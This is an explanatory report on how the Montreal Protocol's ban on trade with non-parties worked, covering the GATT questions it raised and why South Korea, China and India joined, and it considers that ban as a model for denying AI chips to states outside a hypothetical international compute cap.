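# The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties as a model for rules on the supply of AI chips

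## The ozone treaty's trade ban and the proposal to apply it to AI chips

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 international treaty that limits, and in most cases ends, the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its 198 parties are 197 states and the European Union. One article forbids the parties to trade those chemicals with non-parties, the states that have not joined. Some people who want an international limit on the training of powerful AI systems see that rule as a model. A state outside such an agreement could undo the work of the states inside it, a problem the ozone negotiators also faced. Under their proposal, the countries that control the supply of AI chips would refuse to sell them to any state that has not accepted the limit.

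### What CFCs did to the ozone layer

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. A layer of it between 10 and 50 kilometres above the ground absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation (UV-B). Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are artificial chemicals that industry valued because they are cheap, non-toxic, non-flammable and very stable. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic circuits.

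In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the stability of CFCs allows them to damage the ozone layer. Because CFCs neither break down in the lower atmosphere nor wash out in rain, they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine, which starts a chain of reactions that destroys ozone. Later measurements confirmed this. *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich industrial states, put the loss at about 5 per cent a decade over the middle and higher latitudes. In 1995 the seasonal "hole" over Antarctica covered 22 million square kilometres, roughly twice the area of Europe. A 1 per cent loss of ozone lets through 1 to 2 per cent more UV-B, which the OECD equated with 100,000 to 150,000 extra cataract cases a year worldwide. More UV-B also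 means more skin cancer, lower crop yields and damage to marine life.

Giving up CFCs looked expensive. American industry used a third of the world's output, and more than $128 billion of equipment installed in the United States depended on the chemicals. Companies argued that no acceptable substitute existed. In March 1985 governments agreed the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty that committed them to cooperate on research and set out how to negotiate later protocols, but controlled no chemicals. Evidence of the Antarctic ozone hole appeared two months later. In October 1986 DuPont, the main American producer, announced that alternatives could be on the market in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Negotiators agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989.

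### What the treaty required, and how it grew

The original Protocol covered eight "controlled substances", five CFCs and three halons (related compounds used in fire extinguishers). Parties had to cut CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998 and freeze halons at their 1986 level in the early 1990s. The 1987 text, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1990), defines a controlled substance as a listed chemical, alone or in a mixture. This includes CFC in a storage drum but excludes any chemical already inside a manufactured product, such as a finished refrigerator.

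The limits apply to both production and consumption, because a limit on only one of them would have favoured some regions' industries over others. The treaty defines consumption by a formula:

consumption = production + imports − exports

From the start, the Montreal Protocol defined a country's consumption of controlled substances as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 consumes 70, regardless of how much its citizens use that year. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per head each year got ten extra years to comply. They are known as Article 5 countries, after the article that grants the delay.

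Halving CFC use, as the 1987 terms required, would not have been enough. The OECD cites Dutch and American researchers who estimated that skin cancer rates would quadruple by 2100 without a treaty and double under the 1987 terms. Under the stricter rules the parties had agreed by 1992, the researchers expected rates to peak around 2060 at about 10 per cent above the existing level. The treaty's success therefore depended on the parties being able to change it, which they can do in two ways.

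An adjustment changes the timetable for a chemical that is already on the list. The parties can pass one by majority vote, though in practice they have sought consensus. It binds every party six months later, including any that opposed it. For developed countries, adjustments turned the 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998 into an almost complete phase-out by the end of 1995.

An amendment adds new chemicals or new articles, and it binds only the states that ratify it. A state can therefore be a party for one chemical and a non-party for another, and the trade ban applies to it only for the chemicals for which it is a non-party. In 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, 116 had ratified the London Amendment of 1990 and 72 had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992, so 91 parties to the Protocol were still non-parties for Copenhagen's additions. There have been five amendments, according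 to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). The latest, agreed in Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many uses and do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases.

Forty-six governments signed the Montreal Protocol at the beginning, and very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before 1990. That year the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay developing members' agreed extra costs of giving up the chemicals. Membership then grew quickly, and by 1997 only 24 states remained outside. They had about 120 million people in total, and none was a significant producer or consumer of the chemicals. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty. The Stimson Center, drawing on the 2022 scientific assessment, reports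 that scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by the middle of this century.

### Free riding and leakage

The ozone layer is what economists call a public good. Nobody can shut a country out of its protection, and one country's use of it leaves no less for the others. A tonne of a given CFC does the same damage wherever it escapes. A government that stays outside the treaty can therefore free ride, benefiting from the repair of the ozone layer while others pay for it.

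A treaty that closes down an industry makes free riding more tempting, since the outsider can also pick up the business. Suppose the parties cut their CFC production. People inside the treaty still own refrigerators and air conditioners that need refilling, so the price goes up. A plant in a non-party state now has customers it did not have before. A chemical company in a member state may decide to move its own plant there and ship the CFCs back, or ship back refrigerators that contain them. The movement of a restricted activity to places where the restriction does not apply is called leakage, and a ratio measures it:

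leakage rate = increase outside the agreement ÷ reduction inside it

If the parties cut output by 100,000 tonnes and output elsewhere rises by 40,000 tonnes in response, the leakage rate is 40 per cent and the net reduction is 60,000 tonnes. At 100 per cent, production moves to other countries and the total does not fall. The parties would presumably become less willing to keep cutting long before leakage reached that level, as their workers and shareholders saw the trade move abroad.

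The ban on trade with non-parties addressed this problem. The original *Article 4*, reproduced by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, gave each party a year from the treaty's entry into force to stop importing controlled substances from non-parties. According to the OECD, the trade rules were meant to draw states into the treaty and, where that failed, to remove the profit in moving production to a non-party and selling back to members. By 1997 the OECD knew of very few cases in which companies had moved plants to escape the controls. It did not attribute this to the ban alone, because the Multilateral Fund had also brought countries into the treaty, and companies have little reason to relocate when there is almost nowhere outside the treaty to go.

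### Accelerators, compute caps and host states

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. Developers train it by running data through it and correcting the numbers a little each time, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for that arithmetic. Companies install accelerators by the thousand in data centres. Nvidia's H100 is a well-known example, and analysts often express a mixed stock of chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would have the same computing power.

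The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, each of which is called a FLOP. Roughly,

total FLOP = number of chips × operations each chip completes per second × seconds of training

Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, and half as many chips would need 200 days. Within practical limits, the number of chips an owner has therefore determines how soon they can complete a run of a given size.

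Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines a compute cap, under which states limit the total computing power used to train an AI and raise the limit in steps as agreed conditions are met. The cap would slow AI development without stopping it, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models trained with the same amount of computation.

The cap's weak point is that a state enforces its rules mainly on its own territory. Whether the cap binds a given set of chips therefore depends on the host state, the one where the data centre stands, whoever owns the chips or rents time on them. A host that has accepted the cap can send inspectors to enforce it. In a host state that has not accepted it, local companies can train models of any size, and so can foreign companies that move their work there to avoid the cap. A party could order its own companies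 to respect the cap abroad, but it would have no such authority over a non-party's companies.

Finke assumes that the NATO states and China have signed and that some non-signatories have a much smaller but not negligible capacity to build advanced AI. In this scenario, one of the non-signatories gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build the facilities. The chips put it on roughly equal terms with the leading signatories, which may not have long to react. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a leading-edge data centre so far took around four months, and therefore recommends allowing signatories to withdraw at four months' notice.

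A single well-equipped outsider could therefore make the whole cap fail. Finke suggests that if a non-signatory gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories, this might count as a "fundamental change of circumstances", which under the general law of treaties can release states from their obligations. Finke also holds that the important risks of AI fall on all of humanity, including people in states that develop none of it. If that is right, a non-party that hosted data centres would free ride on whatever safety the parties' restraint provided, and could also win the data-centre business.

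The four-month figure is based on the assumption that the signatories have no reliable way to prevent or predict a build-up of chips in a non-party. A ban on selling accelerators to non-parties is meant to give them one. It would act on the first term of the formula above, because a non-party with few chips would take too long to complete a run at the cap for the attempt to be worthwhile. Some draft agreements on AI already contain such a rule.

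### No compute cap exists yet

As of early December 2026, no treaty caps the computation used to train AI, and the governments that would matter most are not publicly negotiating one. The United States and China have opened a dialogue on what the Trump administration calls superintelligence, or SI. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue covered methods for testing models before release, ways to keep human judgment in command, and a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He mentioned no limit on compute. Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control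 of military SI*. President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Twenty countries and the European Union have called for AI to be kept under human control, possibly through a global oversight body, according to an opinion article in The Indian Express, *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. The United States, China and India did not sign the call. The article calls the existing international principles and declarations "vocabulary without obligation", which seems fair.

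The closest thing to a club of chip suppliers is the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026. In it, the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to Voice of America's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The pledge is about securing supply, and the terms that Voice of America reports include no cap that anyone could join.

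Proposals for limits have also come from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, set out principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One of them, as UA.News explains in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), is that the law should slow the most powerful models, either by limiting the computing power companies devote to advancing AI or by barring models above a certain level of capability that lack adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the capability thresholds. Even if Congress chose the compute limit, the law would not bind other host states.

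### The question

The case for a chip ban therefore concerns a hypothetical treaty in which a group of states agrees on a compute cap. It depends on whether the states that control chip production could refuse to sell accelerators to hosts outside the treaty, whether that refusal would make those hosts join, and whether the ban would hold for years despite smugglers, companies that rent chips across borders, rival chip-makers, and the suppliers' own wish to sell.

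The ban could protect the cap without winning a new member, since a host that cannot buy chips might still decline to join and do without them. If hosts did join quickly, suppliers would not have to keep refusing sales for long. The OECD similarly observed that the ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-parties no longer had any practical effect once nearly every state was a party.

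## Article 4: how the ban on trade with non-parties works

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol requires each member government to restrict trade between companies on its territory and states outside the treaty. It covers the controlled substances, products that contain them or were manufactured using them, and the technology for producing them. Only the rules on the substances themselves are flat prohibitions, while the others leave governments some way to avoid imposing a ban.

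The 1987 version of Article 4 had eight paragraphs. The parties added trade rules as they brought new chemicals under control, and the current version, which UNEP publishes, has seven paragraphs on imports and seven on exports.

### Imports and exports of the chemicals

Parties had to stop importing the chemicals in Annex A of the treaty, the first five CFCs and three halons, from non-parties by 1 January 1990. After that date, a CFC producer in a non-party state could sell at home or to other non-parties, but no longer to the industrial countries that had joined, which used most of the world's supply.

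The ban on exports to non-parties came three years later, on 1 January 1993. In the original text, which UNEP also keeps, it applied only to Article 5 parties (developing countries with low consumption), so developed countries could continue exporting to non-parties. As late as February 1987, when the negotiators' sub-group on trade met in Vienna, its draft article contained no ban on exporting the chemicals, according to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987). Members had raised the subject but agreed only that it needed more discussion.

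The London Amendment of 1990 removed the distinction by requiring every party that ratified it to ban exports of the Annex A chemicals to non-parties from the same date in 1993.

The export ban was the more serious of the two for a country with no CFC plant of its own, because it cut off supply. The OECD points out that a non-party stood to lose the chemicals entirely, while a party could phase them out gradually. Developing parties could keep using CFCs until 2010, and developed parties could produce up to 15 per cent of their 1986 output to supply them, even after their own phase-out.

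For most of the later chemicals the import and export bans began together. The dates come from the OECD and from UNEP's current text.

| Chemicals | Imports from non-parties banned | Exports to non-parties banned | List of products containing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex A: five main CFCs, three halons | January 1990 | January 1993 | In force May 1992 |
| Annex B: other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | August 1993 | August 1993 | Required, never drawn up |
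| HBFCs (little-used relatives of halons) | June 1995 | June 1995 | Required, never drawn up |
| HCFCs (weaker substitutes for CFCs) | January 2004 | January 2004 | Not required |
| Methyl bromide (a pesticide) | Within a year of the 1997 amendment's entry into force | The same | Not required |
| HFCs (the Kigali Amendment's greenhouse gases) | When the relevant paragraph enters into force | The same | Not required |

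### Counting exports to non-parties as consumption

A second rule on exports is outside Article 4, in the article on how parties calculate their consumption. A party normally subtracts its exports, but from 1 January 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. This rule was already in the 1987 treaty, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) prints it alongside the later amendments.

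Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of a CFC and imports none. It exports 20 tonnes to parties and 10 to non-parties, so its own users get 70.

If it deducts all exports: 100 + 0 − 20 − 10 = 70

If it cannot deduct exports to non-parties: 100 + 0 − 20 = 80

The country's production and shipments have not changed, but its counted consumption has risen by 10 tonnes. If its limit is 75 tonnes, it complied under the old count but is 5 tonnes over under the new one. It could keep selling to its non-party customers by cutting production to 95 tonnes, which would leave 65 for its own users. It could stop those sales. Or it could persuade the customers to join the treaty, which would make all 30 tonnes of exports deductible and return the count to 70 without any cuts at home. According to the OECD, the rule was meant to encourage exporting countries to persuade their customers to join.

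In the real calculation, a party first multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which compares the damage a tonne of it does with the damage a tonne of CFC-11 does. It then adds up the results within each group of chemicals. A hundred tonnes of CFC-11 count as 100, and a hundred tonnes of an HCFC count as 11 or less. A separate limit applies to production.

The formula was a compromise. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), on the February 1987 session in Vienna, records an argument about what to limit. The United States favoured "adjusted production", meaning production plus imports, minus exports and whatever a country recycled or destroyed. The European Community thought this too complicated and wanted to limit production alone. One expert proposed the simpler formula that the treaty adopted and suggested calling it "consumption". Under the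 Community's proposal, every exported tonne would have counted against the country that made it, whoever bought it. The 1993 rule has that effect only for sales to non-parties.

It may also explain why the original export ban covered only Article 5 parties. Exports to non-parties already raised a developed party's consumption count, which made its limits harder to meet. A developing party had ten years before the cuts applied to it, so a higher count would have deterred it much less. Without the ban, it could have built up a business supplying non-parties.

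Once the London Amendment was in force, the two rules overlapped. A party bound by the amendment could not lawfully make the 10-tonne sale in the example, so the question of deducting it rarely came up. The accounting rule mattered mainly for developed parties that had not yet ratified it, and for companies planning ahead between 1987 and 1993. In 1989 the parties closed a related gap by agreeing that no provision of the treaty allowed a country to increase its production to export to non-parties.

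### Products that contain the chemicals

The treaty does not count CFCs inside a finished product as controlled substances, so without paragraph 3 a manufacturer in a non-party state could have kept selling refrigerators filled with CFCs to parties. Paragraph 3 required the parties to draw up a list of products containing the Annex A chemicals and then ban imports of those products from non-parties.

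The list became Annex D to the treaty. It covers six groups of goods:

- air conditioners for cars and trucks
- domestic and commercial refrigeration, air-conditioning and heat-pump equipment
- aerosols, except medical ones
- portable fire extinguishers
- insulation boards, panels and pipe covers
- pre-polymers, which are half-made plastics used in foams

Annex D took effect on 27 May 1992, and parties then had a year to put the import ban in place. (The OECD's summary box dates the ban to May 1992, but its fuller account and the treaty both include the extra year.) The parties also agreed on customs codes for the goods, which were needed because a customs officer cannot tell by looking at a refrigerator which refrigerant it contains.

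A government could opt out by objecting to the list. The Ozone Secretariat's handbook mentions one objector, Singapore. At the parties' meeting in November 1992, Singapore said it intended to withdraw its objection for most of the list, including vehicle air conditioners and domestic refrigerators, but not for aerosols or commercial cooling equipment. It could therefore continue to import those from non-parties without breaking the treaty.

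Paragraph 3 also restricts only what parties buy from non-parties, not what they sell to them. After 1993, a party could not ship a drum of CFC to a non-party, but nothing in Article 4 prevented it from shipping an air conditioner containing CFC.

The treaty called for similar lists for Annex B and for HBFCs. The parties took up the subject more than once, according to the decision titles indexed in UNEP's *Restrictions on trade with non-parties*, but they never drew up the lists. The OECD explains that the chemicals would have been phased out before the import bans could start and that the main producing countries had already joined, so the benefit to the ozone layer would not have justified the work. The treaty did not call for a list for methyl bromide, which farmers and shippers use to kill pests in soil, stores and cargo. The parties' technical experts could not find a product that contained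 it in any real sense. Trade with non-parties in the chemical itself, in cylinders and cans, is nonetheless banned.

### Products made with the chemicals

In the 1980s manufacturers used CFCs to make many goods that contained none when finished. Electronics firms cleaned circuit boards with CFCs, and food companies used them for flash freezing. Paragraph 4 required the parties to decide whether banning or restricting imports of such goods from non-parties was feasible. If they decided it was, they would draw up another list, to which parties would have the same right to object.

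This was potentially the most expensive part of Article 4 for an exporting country, because the ban might have covered its whole electronics industry. South Korea, which exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, had reason to worry.

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, the expert body that advises the parties, studied the question in 1993. Enforcement depended on whether an importing country could find out how a product was made. Laboratories could detect traces of the chemicals in some goods, at high cost, but could find nothing in others, including electronics cleaned with CFCs during manufacture. A customs service would have had to test an enormous variety of imports for tiny residues or take the exporter's word. The panel concluded that the cost far outweighed any benefit to the ozone layer.

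The parties agreed, and they have never imposed such a ban or restriction. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, adopted at their Bangkok meeting that year, they found it "not feasible" at that stage and asked the panel to review the matter at regular intervals.

The restriction was therefore only a possibility from 1987 to 1993, but it may still have had an effect. A government deciding in 1989 whether to join could not know that the experts would find the restriction unworkable, and the OECD thinks that it sent exporters a very strong signal. Making the threat required little of the parties, and they never had to show that they could carry it out.

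### Technology, plants and export credit

A chemical company moving to a non-party state would need equipment, know-how and perhaps a loan guarantee from its home government. Paragraphs 5 and 6 cover these in softer terms than the trade bans.

Paragraph 5 of the 1987 text required each party to "discourage" the export to non-parties of technology for producing and using the controlled substances. The February 1987 draft had "ban", "restrict" and "discourage" in square brackets as alternatives, and the negotiators chose the weakest. The London Amendment strengthened the wording slightly, so that parties now undertake to discourage such exports to the fullest practicable extent, but it still does not prohibit them. A private company could use its own money to sell a CFC plant to a non-party without putting its government in breach of the treaty, as long as the government had made some effort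 to dissuade it.

Paragraph 6 is firmer but narrower. It bars parties from giving new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exporting anything that would help a non-party produce the chemicals. Large industrial plants are often sold with this kind of help, so the rule may have stopped more deals than its modest wording suggests. It covers only help with production, although the February draft had also covered use. Under paragraph 7, neither rule applies to equipment for containing, recovering, recycling or destroying the chemicals, or to technology for developing substitutes.

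It is hard to know how thoroughly governments carried out Article 4 as a whole. In 1991 the parties asked each other to tell the Secretariat what they had done, but by November 1992 only some had replied, so the parties asked the others again. They later added two articles to combat smuggling. Article 4A bans a party that still makes a chemical after its phase-out date from exporting used or recycled stocks of it, except for destruction. Article 4B requires licences for imports and exports.

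### Non-parties that comply, and parties that count as non-parties

Paragraph 8 of Article 4 lets some non-parties trade as if they had joined the treaty, and paragraph 9 treats some states that have joined as non-parties.

Under paragraph 8, a meeting of the parties can exempt a non-party from the ban if it fully complies with the treaty's controls and has submitted data to show it. The state must also comply with Article 4 itself, so it must refuse trade with other non-parties. The 1987 exemption applied only to imports from such a state, but the amended version also covers exports to it.

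Colombia was the first clear case of a non-party being exempted because it complied with the treaty. In November 1992, less than two months before the export ban began, it had not yet joined, but it had submitted its data and the parties accepted that it was complying. Its exemption ran from 1 January 1993 until the treaty entered into force for it. At the same meeting, the parties agreed that any other non-party could avoid the export bans temporarily if it declared full compliance and sent supporting data by 31 March 1993. This arrangement would last until the next annual meeting, when the parties would make a final decision.

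An exempted country still lacked some of the benefits that parties had. It had no claim on the Multilateral Fund, which pays only parties. There is also no matching exemption from the rule that stops parties from deducting exports to non-parties from their own consumption. On a literal reading, a developed party could sell CFCs to Colombia in early 1993 but could not deduct the sale.

Under paragraph 9, a state can be a party for one chemical and a non-party for another, depending on whether it has agreed to the controls in effect for each. The 1987 treaty did not need such a paragraph because it had only one set of chemicals. Officials at the Global Atmosphere Division (1993), a government office, explained in a fax that parties would count as non-parties for the Annex B chemicals, and be subject to a trade ban, if they did not ratify the London Amendment or send in the relevant data by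 a deadline that year.

The parties limited the ban to the chemicals whose controls a state had not accepted. A state that had joined the original treaty but not the London Amendment could still buy the main CFCs and halons, which the original treaty covered. How much a country lost by refusing an amendment therefore depended on how much it needed the chemicals that the amendment added.

### What the negotiators were trying to do

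The records of the talks show both purposes of the trade rules, which were to widen membership and to keep industry from relocating to non-parties. At the Vienna session in February 1987, the chairman, Winfried Lang of Austria, said that states outside the treaty might seek advantages over those inside it. Argentina's delegate said that if the system excluded developing countries, it would encourage the building of new plants there. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the April session in Geneva records that the United States wanted as many members as possible and wanted staying out to be unprofitable for countries that did not accept their share of responsibility. The European Community wanted a ban on CFC imports from countries that had not signed or implemented the treaty.

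Negotiators later disagreed about the main purpose of the trade controls. Some thought it was to increase participation in the Protocol. Others believed it was to stop industry from relocating to non-parties, and that wider membership was a side effect.

Article 4 gives each side some support. An import ban is the natural tool against relocation because it destroys the market that a relocated factory would have served, whether or not the host country ever joins. The 1987 text had a complete import ban but only a partial export ban, which fits the view that relocation was the first concern. An export ban does little about relocation, since a country that has just acquired a CFC plant does not need to import CFCs. It does put pressure on countries that use the chemicals but cannot make them. In 1990 the parties extended the export ban to all exporters, at the same London meeting where they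 agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. By then their main problem was how to bring in the developing countries.

### Was the ban compatible with trade law?

On its face, Article 4 conflicts with three rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on trade in goods that the World Trade Organization (WTO) now administers.

GATT Article I requires a member to extend any advantage it gives to one country's goods to the same goods from every other member. The London Amendment, for example, added the solvent methyl chloroform to the Montreal Protocol. If Germany accepts the solvent from France, which has ratified the amendment, but refuses it from a GATT member that has not, the excluded country can claim that France has an advantage it was denied. Article XI allows duties but forbids nearly all import and export bans, and Article 4 consists largely of such bans.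 Article XIII requires a country that restricts a product to treat all origins and destinations alike, whereas Article 4 is designed to treat parties and non-parties differently.

The defence rests on the general exceptions in Article XX of the GATT. Paragraph (b) allows measures "necessary" to protect human, animal or plant life or health. Paragraph (g) allows measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, if the country also restricts its own production or consumption. Paragraph (d), on securing compliance with other lawful rules, might also apply. Under the article's opening words, a measure that fits one of these paragraphs must also not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or serve as a disguised restriction on trade.

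Paragraph (g) seems easier to satisfy. The ozone layer can plausibly be called an exhaustible resource, and the parties were closing down their own CFC industries at the same time. Paragraph (b) is harder because it requires the measure to be "necessary". The OECD notes that earlier GATT and WTO panels had refused to call a measure necessary if the country could reasonably have used an alternative that conflicted less with trade rules. An excluded state might have argued that the parties could pay countries to join instead. The parties would have answered that payment does not stop a producer who finds it more profitable to stay out.

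Paragraph 8 of Article 4 matters most for the test of unjustifiable discrimination. The OECD observes that the discrimination does not depend on treaty membership as such, because a non-party can regain its trade by complying. If a government's policy on CFCs counts as one of the "conditions" in a country, then a state that controls CFCs and one that does not are in different conditions, and the parties may treat them differently.

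This argument has a weakness. Paragraph 8 requires compliance with the treaty's main timetable, but only parties can use the ten-year delay for developing countries. Two poor countries could therefore have the same policy and the same low CFC use per head, but be treated differently. The party could trade freely for years, while the non-party would have to meet the rich countries' schedule to do the same. Membership does seem to be what separates them. A panel might have replied that the non-party could have had the delay by joining, but a complainant could still have used the difference to argue discrimination.

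A ban on goods made with CFCs would have been harder to defend than anything the parties adopted. It would have treated two physically identical circuit boards differently because of how their makers had cleaned them, and whether trade law permits that was contested. Because of the 1993 finding, the parties did not have to argue the point.

### The negotiators' legal advice, and the dispute that never came

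Before they signed, the negotiators had considered whether GATT allowed the trade measures. In February 1987, the sub-group on trade provisionally concluded that Article XX(b), and possibly XX(g), would permit the discrimination so long as the parties could clearly show that the measures were not arbitrary or unjustifiable. Several of its experts argued that exempting non-parties in full compliance would mean there was no discrimination at all. The draft article included that exemption, still in brackets, and it became paragraph 8. The group also cited two precedents, the convention on trade in endangered species and a resolution on exporting waste for disposal at sea. It relied on GATT's general exceptions, and its report does not mention the separate exception for national security.

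It is less certain whether GATT's own lawyers advised the group. The group's report does not attribute the conclusion to them, and the attendance lists for the February and April sessions include the World Meteorological Organization, industry federations and environmental groups, but nobody from the GATT secretariat. Delegations could have consulted GATT officials outside the meetings. The record does establish that the negotiators' own legal experts examined the trade rules seven months before the treaty was agreed, and that their opinion was provisional.

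No court or panel ever tested the ban. By 1997, the OECD reports, no government had brought a formal dispute in any forum over the trade provisions of an environmental treaty, including the Montreal Protocol. The OECD's explanation is mostly political. Few governments wanted to attack a treaty that most of the world had signed. The few states still entirely outside it traded little in the chemicals. States that had joined the treaty but not one of its amendments had already accepted its general aims, which made a complaint awkward. The absence of a case is therefore weak evidence of how a panel would have ruled. Nobody brought one even in the early 1990s, which would have been the best time because the bans were new and many more states were outside the treaty.

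The WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*, a chapter by the organisation's secretariat, records that every state had ratified the Protocol by 2009 and its first four amendments by 2014. That left no non-party to complain about the ban on trade in the older chemicals. The rules are relevant again under the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, which 50 parties to the Protocol had not ratified when the secretariat wrote.

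## South Korea, China, India and Taiwan: why they accepted the rules

How much a country lost by staying outside the Montreal Protocol depended mainly on whether it could make the controlled chemicals itself and whether it exported goods to members. Thailand was vulnerable on both counts. It made no CFCs, so the ban on exports to non-parties would have cut it off from its main suppliers. Its electronics industry used CFCs as cleaning solvents, and Thai firms exported 80 to 90 per cent of the products they made with solvents. Thailand joined in 1989. Jha and Hoffmann say in *Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a collection of country studies for the UN's trade and development body, that these two facts played a key role in its decision.

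It is harder to explain why South Korea, China and India accepted the rules, because all three made CFCs themselves. Taiwan followed the treaty's rules even though it could not join.

The governments that wrote the trade ban hoped they would seldom have to use it. After the Montreal conference, the U.S. Department of State told its diplomatic posts in *Cable State 319737* that broad membership during 1988 would minimise the need to impose the restrictions. Most developing countries did not join in 1988 or 1989.

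### South Korea had exports to protect

South Korea had less reason than Thailand to worry about supply. Its factories made 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it consumed in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and the OECD thinks it could probably have become self-sufficient. If that share had kept growing by 16 percentage points a year, it would have reached 100 per cent by 1993, when parties had to stop exporting to non-parties. One year's growth is a weak basis for a forecast, but Jha and Hoffmann also report that the country was already self-sufficient in several CFCs and could expand production. They think the ban on trade in the chemicals themselves had little effect on South Korea's supply.

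South Korea was more worried about its exports. The main markets for its $13.5 billion of electronics exports were the United States and Europe, which had both joined the treaty. The parties might have restricted imports from non-parties of goods made with CFCs, even if the goods did not contain them. They dropped that idea in 1993, the year after South Korea joined. If the government had waited until then, it would have learned that the treaty would not restrict its electronics exports whether it joined or not.

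The trade ban did cover South Korea's refrigerators and air conditioners, which were on the treaty's list of products containing CFCs. Parties had until May 1993 to stop importing these products from non-parties. Jha and Hoffmann found that this rule significantly affected South Korea's export prospects, because technical problems would have made it difficult to develop CFC substitutes for refrigeration and air conditioning. The ban therefore gave South Korea a solid reason to join even without the threat to electronics, though a smaller one than the $13.5 billion figure suggests.

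Jha and Hoffmann accept that the trade rules influenced South Korea's decision, but they take its wait until 1992 as a sign that the rules mattered less than some people claim. This argument is not very strong. The ban on exports to non-parties began in January 1993, and the ban on importing refrigerators from them began a few months later. A government that cared only about the bans would have had little reason to join much before 1992, and waiting gave its chemical industry more time to grow.

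According to the OECD, South Korea also had the same reasons to join as other countries: public concern about the ozone layer, the prospect of financial help, technical cooperation on substitutes, and the ten-year grace period for developing countries. The rule against deducting exports to non-parties also gave its suppliers a reason to press it to join. The large multinational companies had also made clear that they were giving up the chemicals and that new technology would replace them.

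The money and the grace period fit South Korea badly. Early estimates of what it would cost the country to adapt were much higher than anything it could expect from the Multilateral Fund. It also used too much of the chemicals to qualify as an Article 5 country. In 1992 it consumed 0.62 kilograms per head, about twice the limit. Jha and Hoffmann say that it therefore joined without the grace period and had to pay into the Fund. (The OECD's version is that the parties first classed it as a developing country and reclassified it soon afterwards.)

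South Korea then cut its consumption by more than half in 1993, to 0.29 kilograms per head. At their 1994 meeting in Nairobi, the parties restored its Article 5 status, which gave it the grace period and ended its obligation to contribute to the Fund. In return, South Korea accepted a resolution asking reinstated countries not to draw on the Fund. Jha and Hoffmann note that this cost it little, because the available money would have fallen far short of its expenses.

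The companies' change of course probably mattered more. Korean electronics firms sold to customers who were moving away from CFCs, and cheap substitutes for CFC cleaning soon appeared. South Korea phased out the chemicals fastest in electronics and aerosols. O'Connor's *Policy and Entrepreneurial Responses to the Montreal Protocol* compared how six Asian economies, including South Korea and Taiwan, responded to the treaty. Those that had set quotas were already very effective at reducing CFC use, and firms achieved substantial reductions through conservation alone. If the industry was going to change its cleaning methods anyway, joining the treaty was a smaller burden on it than the export figures imply.

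### China and India held out for money

China and India consumed little when the negotiations began. The OECD gives these figures for the main CFCs and halons, in tonnes weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone:

| Country or region | 1986 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 364,000 | −91 |
| European Community (later Union) | 343,000 | 39,700 |
| China | 46,600 | 90,900 |
| South Korea | 11,500 | 13,100 |
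| Thailand | 4,660 | 7,230 |
| India | 2,390 | 7,000 |

(The American figure for 1994 is negative because manufacturers turned stockpiled chemicals into other products.)

The other governments worried about what would happen when hundreds of millions more people could afford refrigerators. China and India had nearly 40 per cent of the world's population, or about two billion people. At 0.3 kilograms per head, the limit for an Article 5 country, they would have consumed about 600,000 tonnes a year. The United States and the European Community together consumed 707,000 tonnes in 1986, so growth in China and India could have replaced most of the consumption they were giving up.

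The trade ban put limited pressure on China and India. Both could make their own CFCs, and their home markets were big enough to keep their plants running. Jha and Hoffmann's study of India found that the makers of aerosols and foams sold mainly at home and did not depend on imported chemicals, so trade hardly affected their decisions.

The trade ban affected India's chemical producers. They were installing more CFC capacity than the home market needed, which suggests they planned to export, but they could not sell to any party to the Protocol while India stayed out. Jha and Hoffmann conclude that the trade rules may have had a limited effect on India's decision to join and that the offer of money and technology had a greater one.

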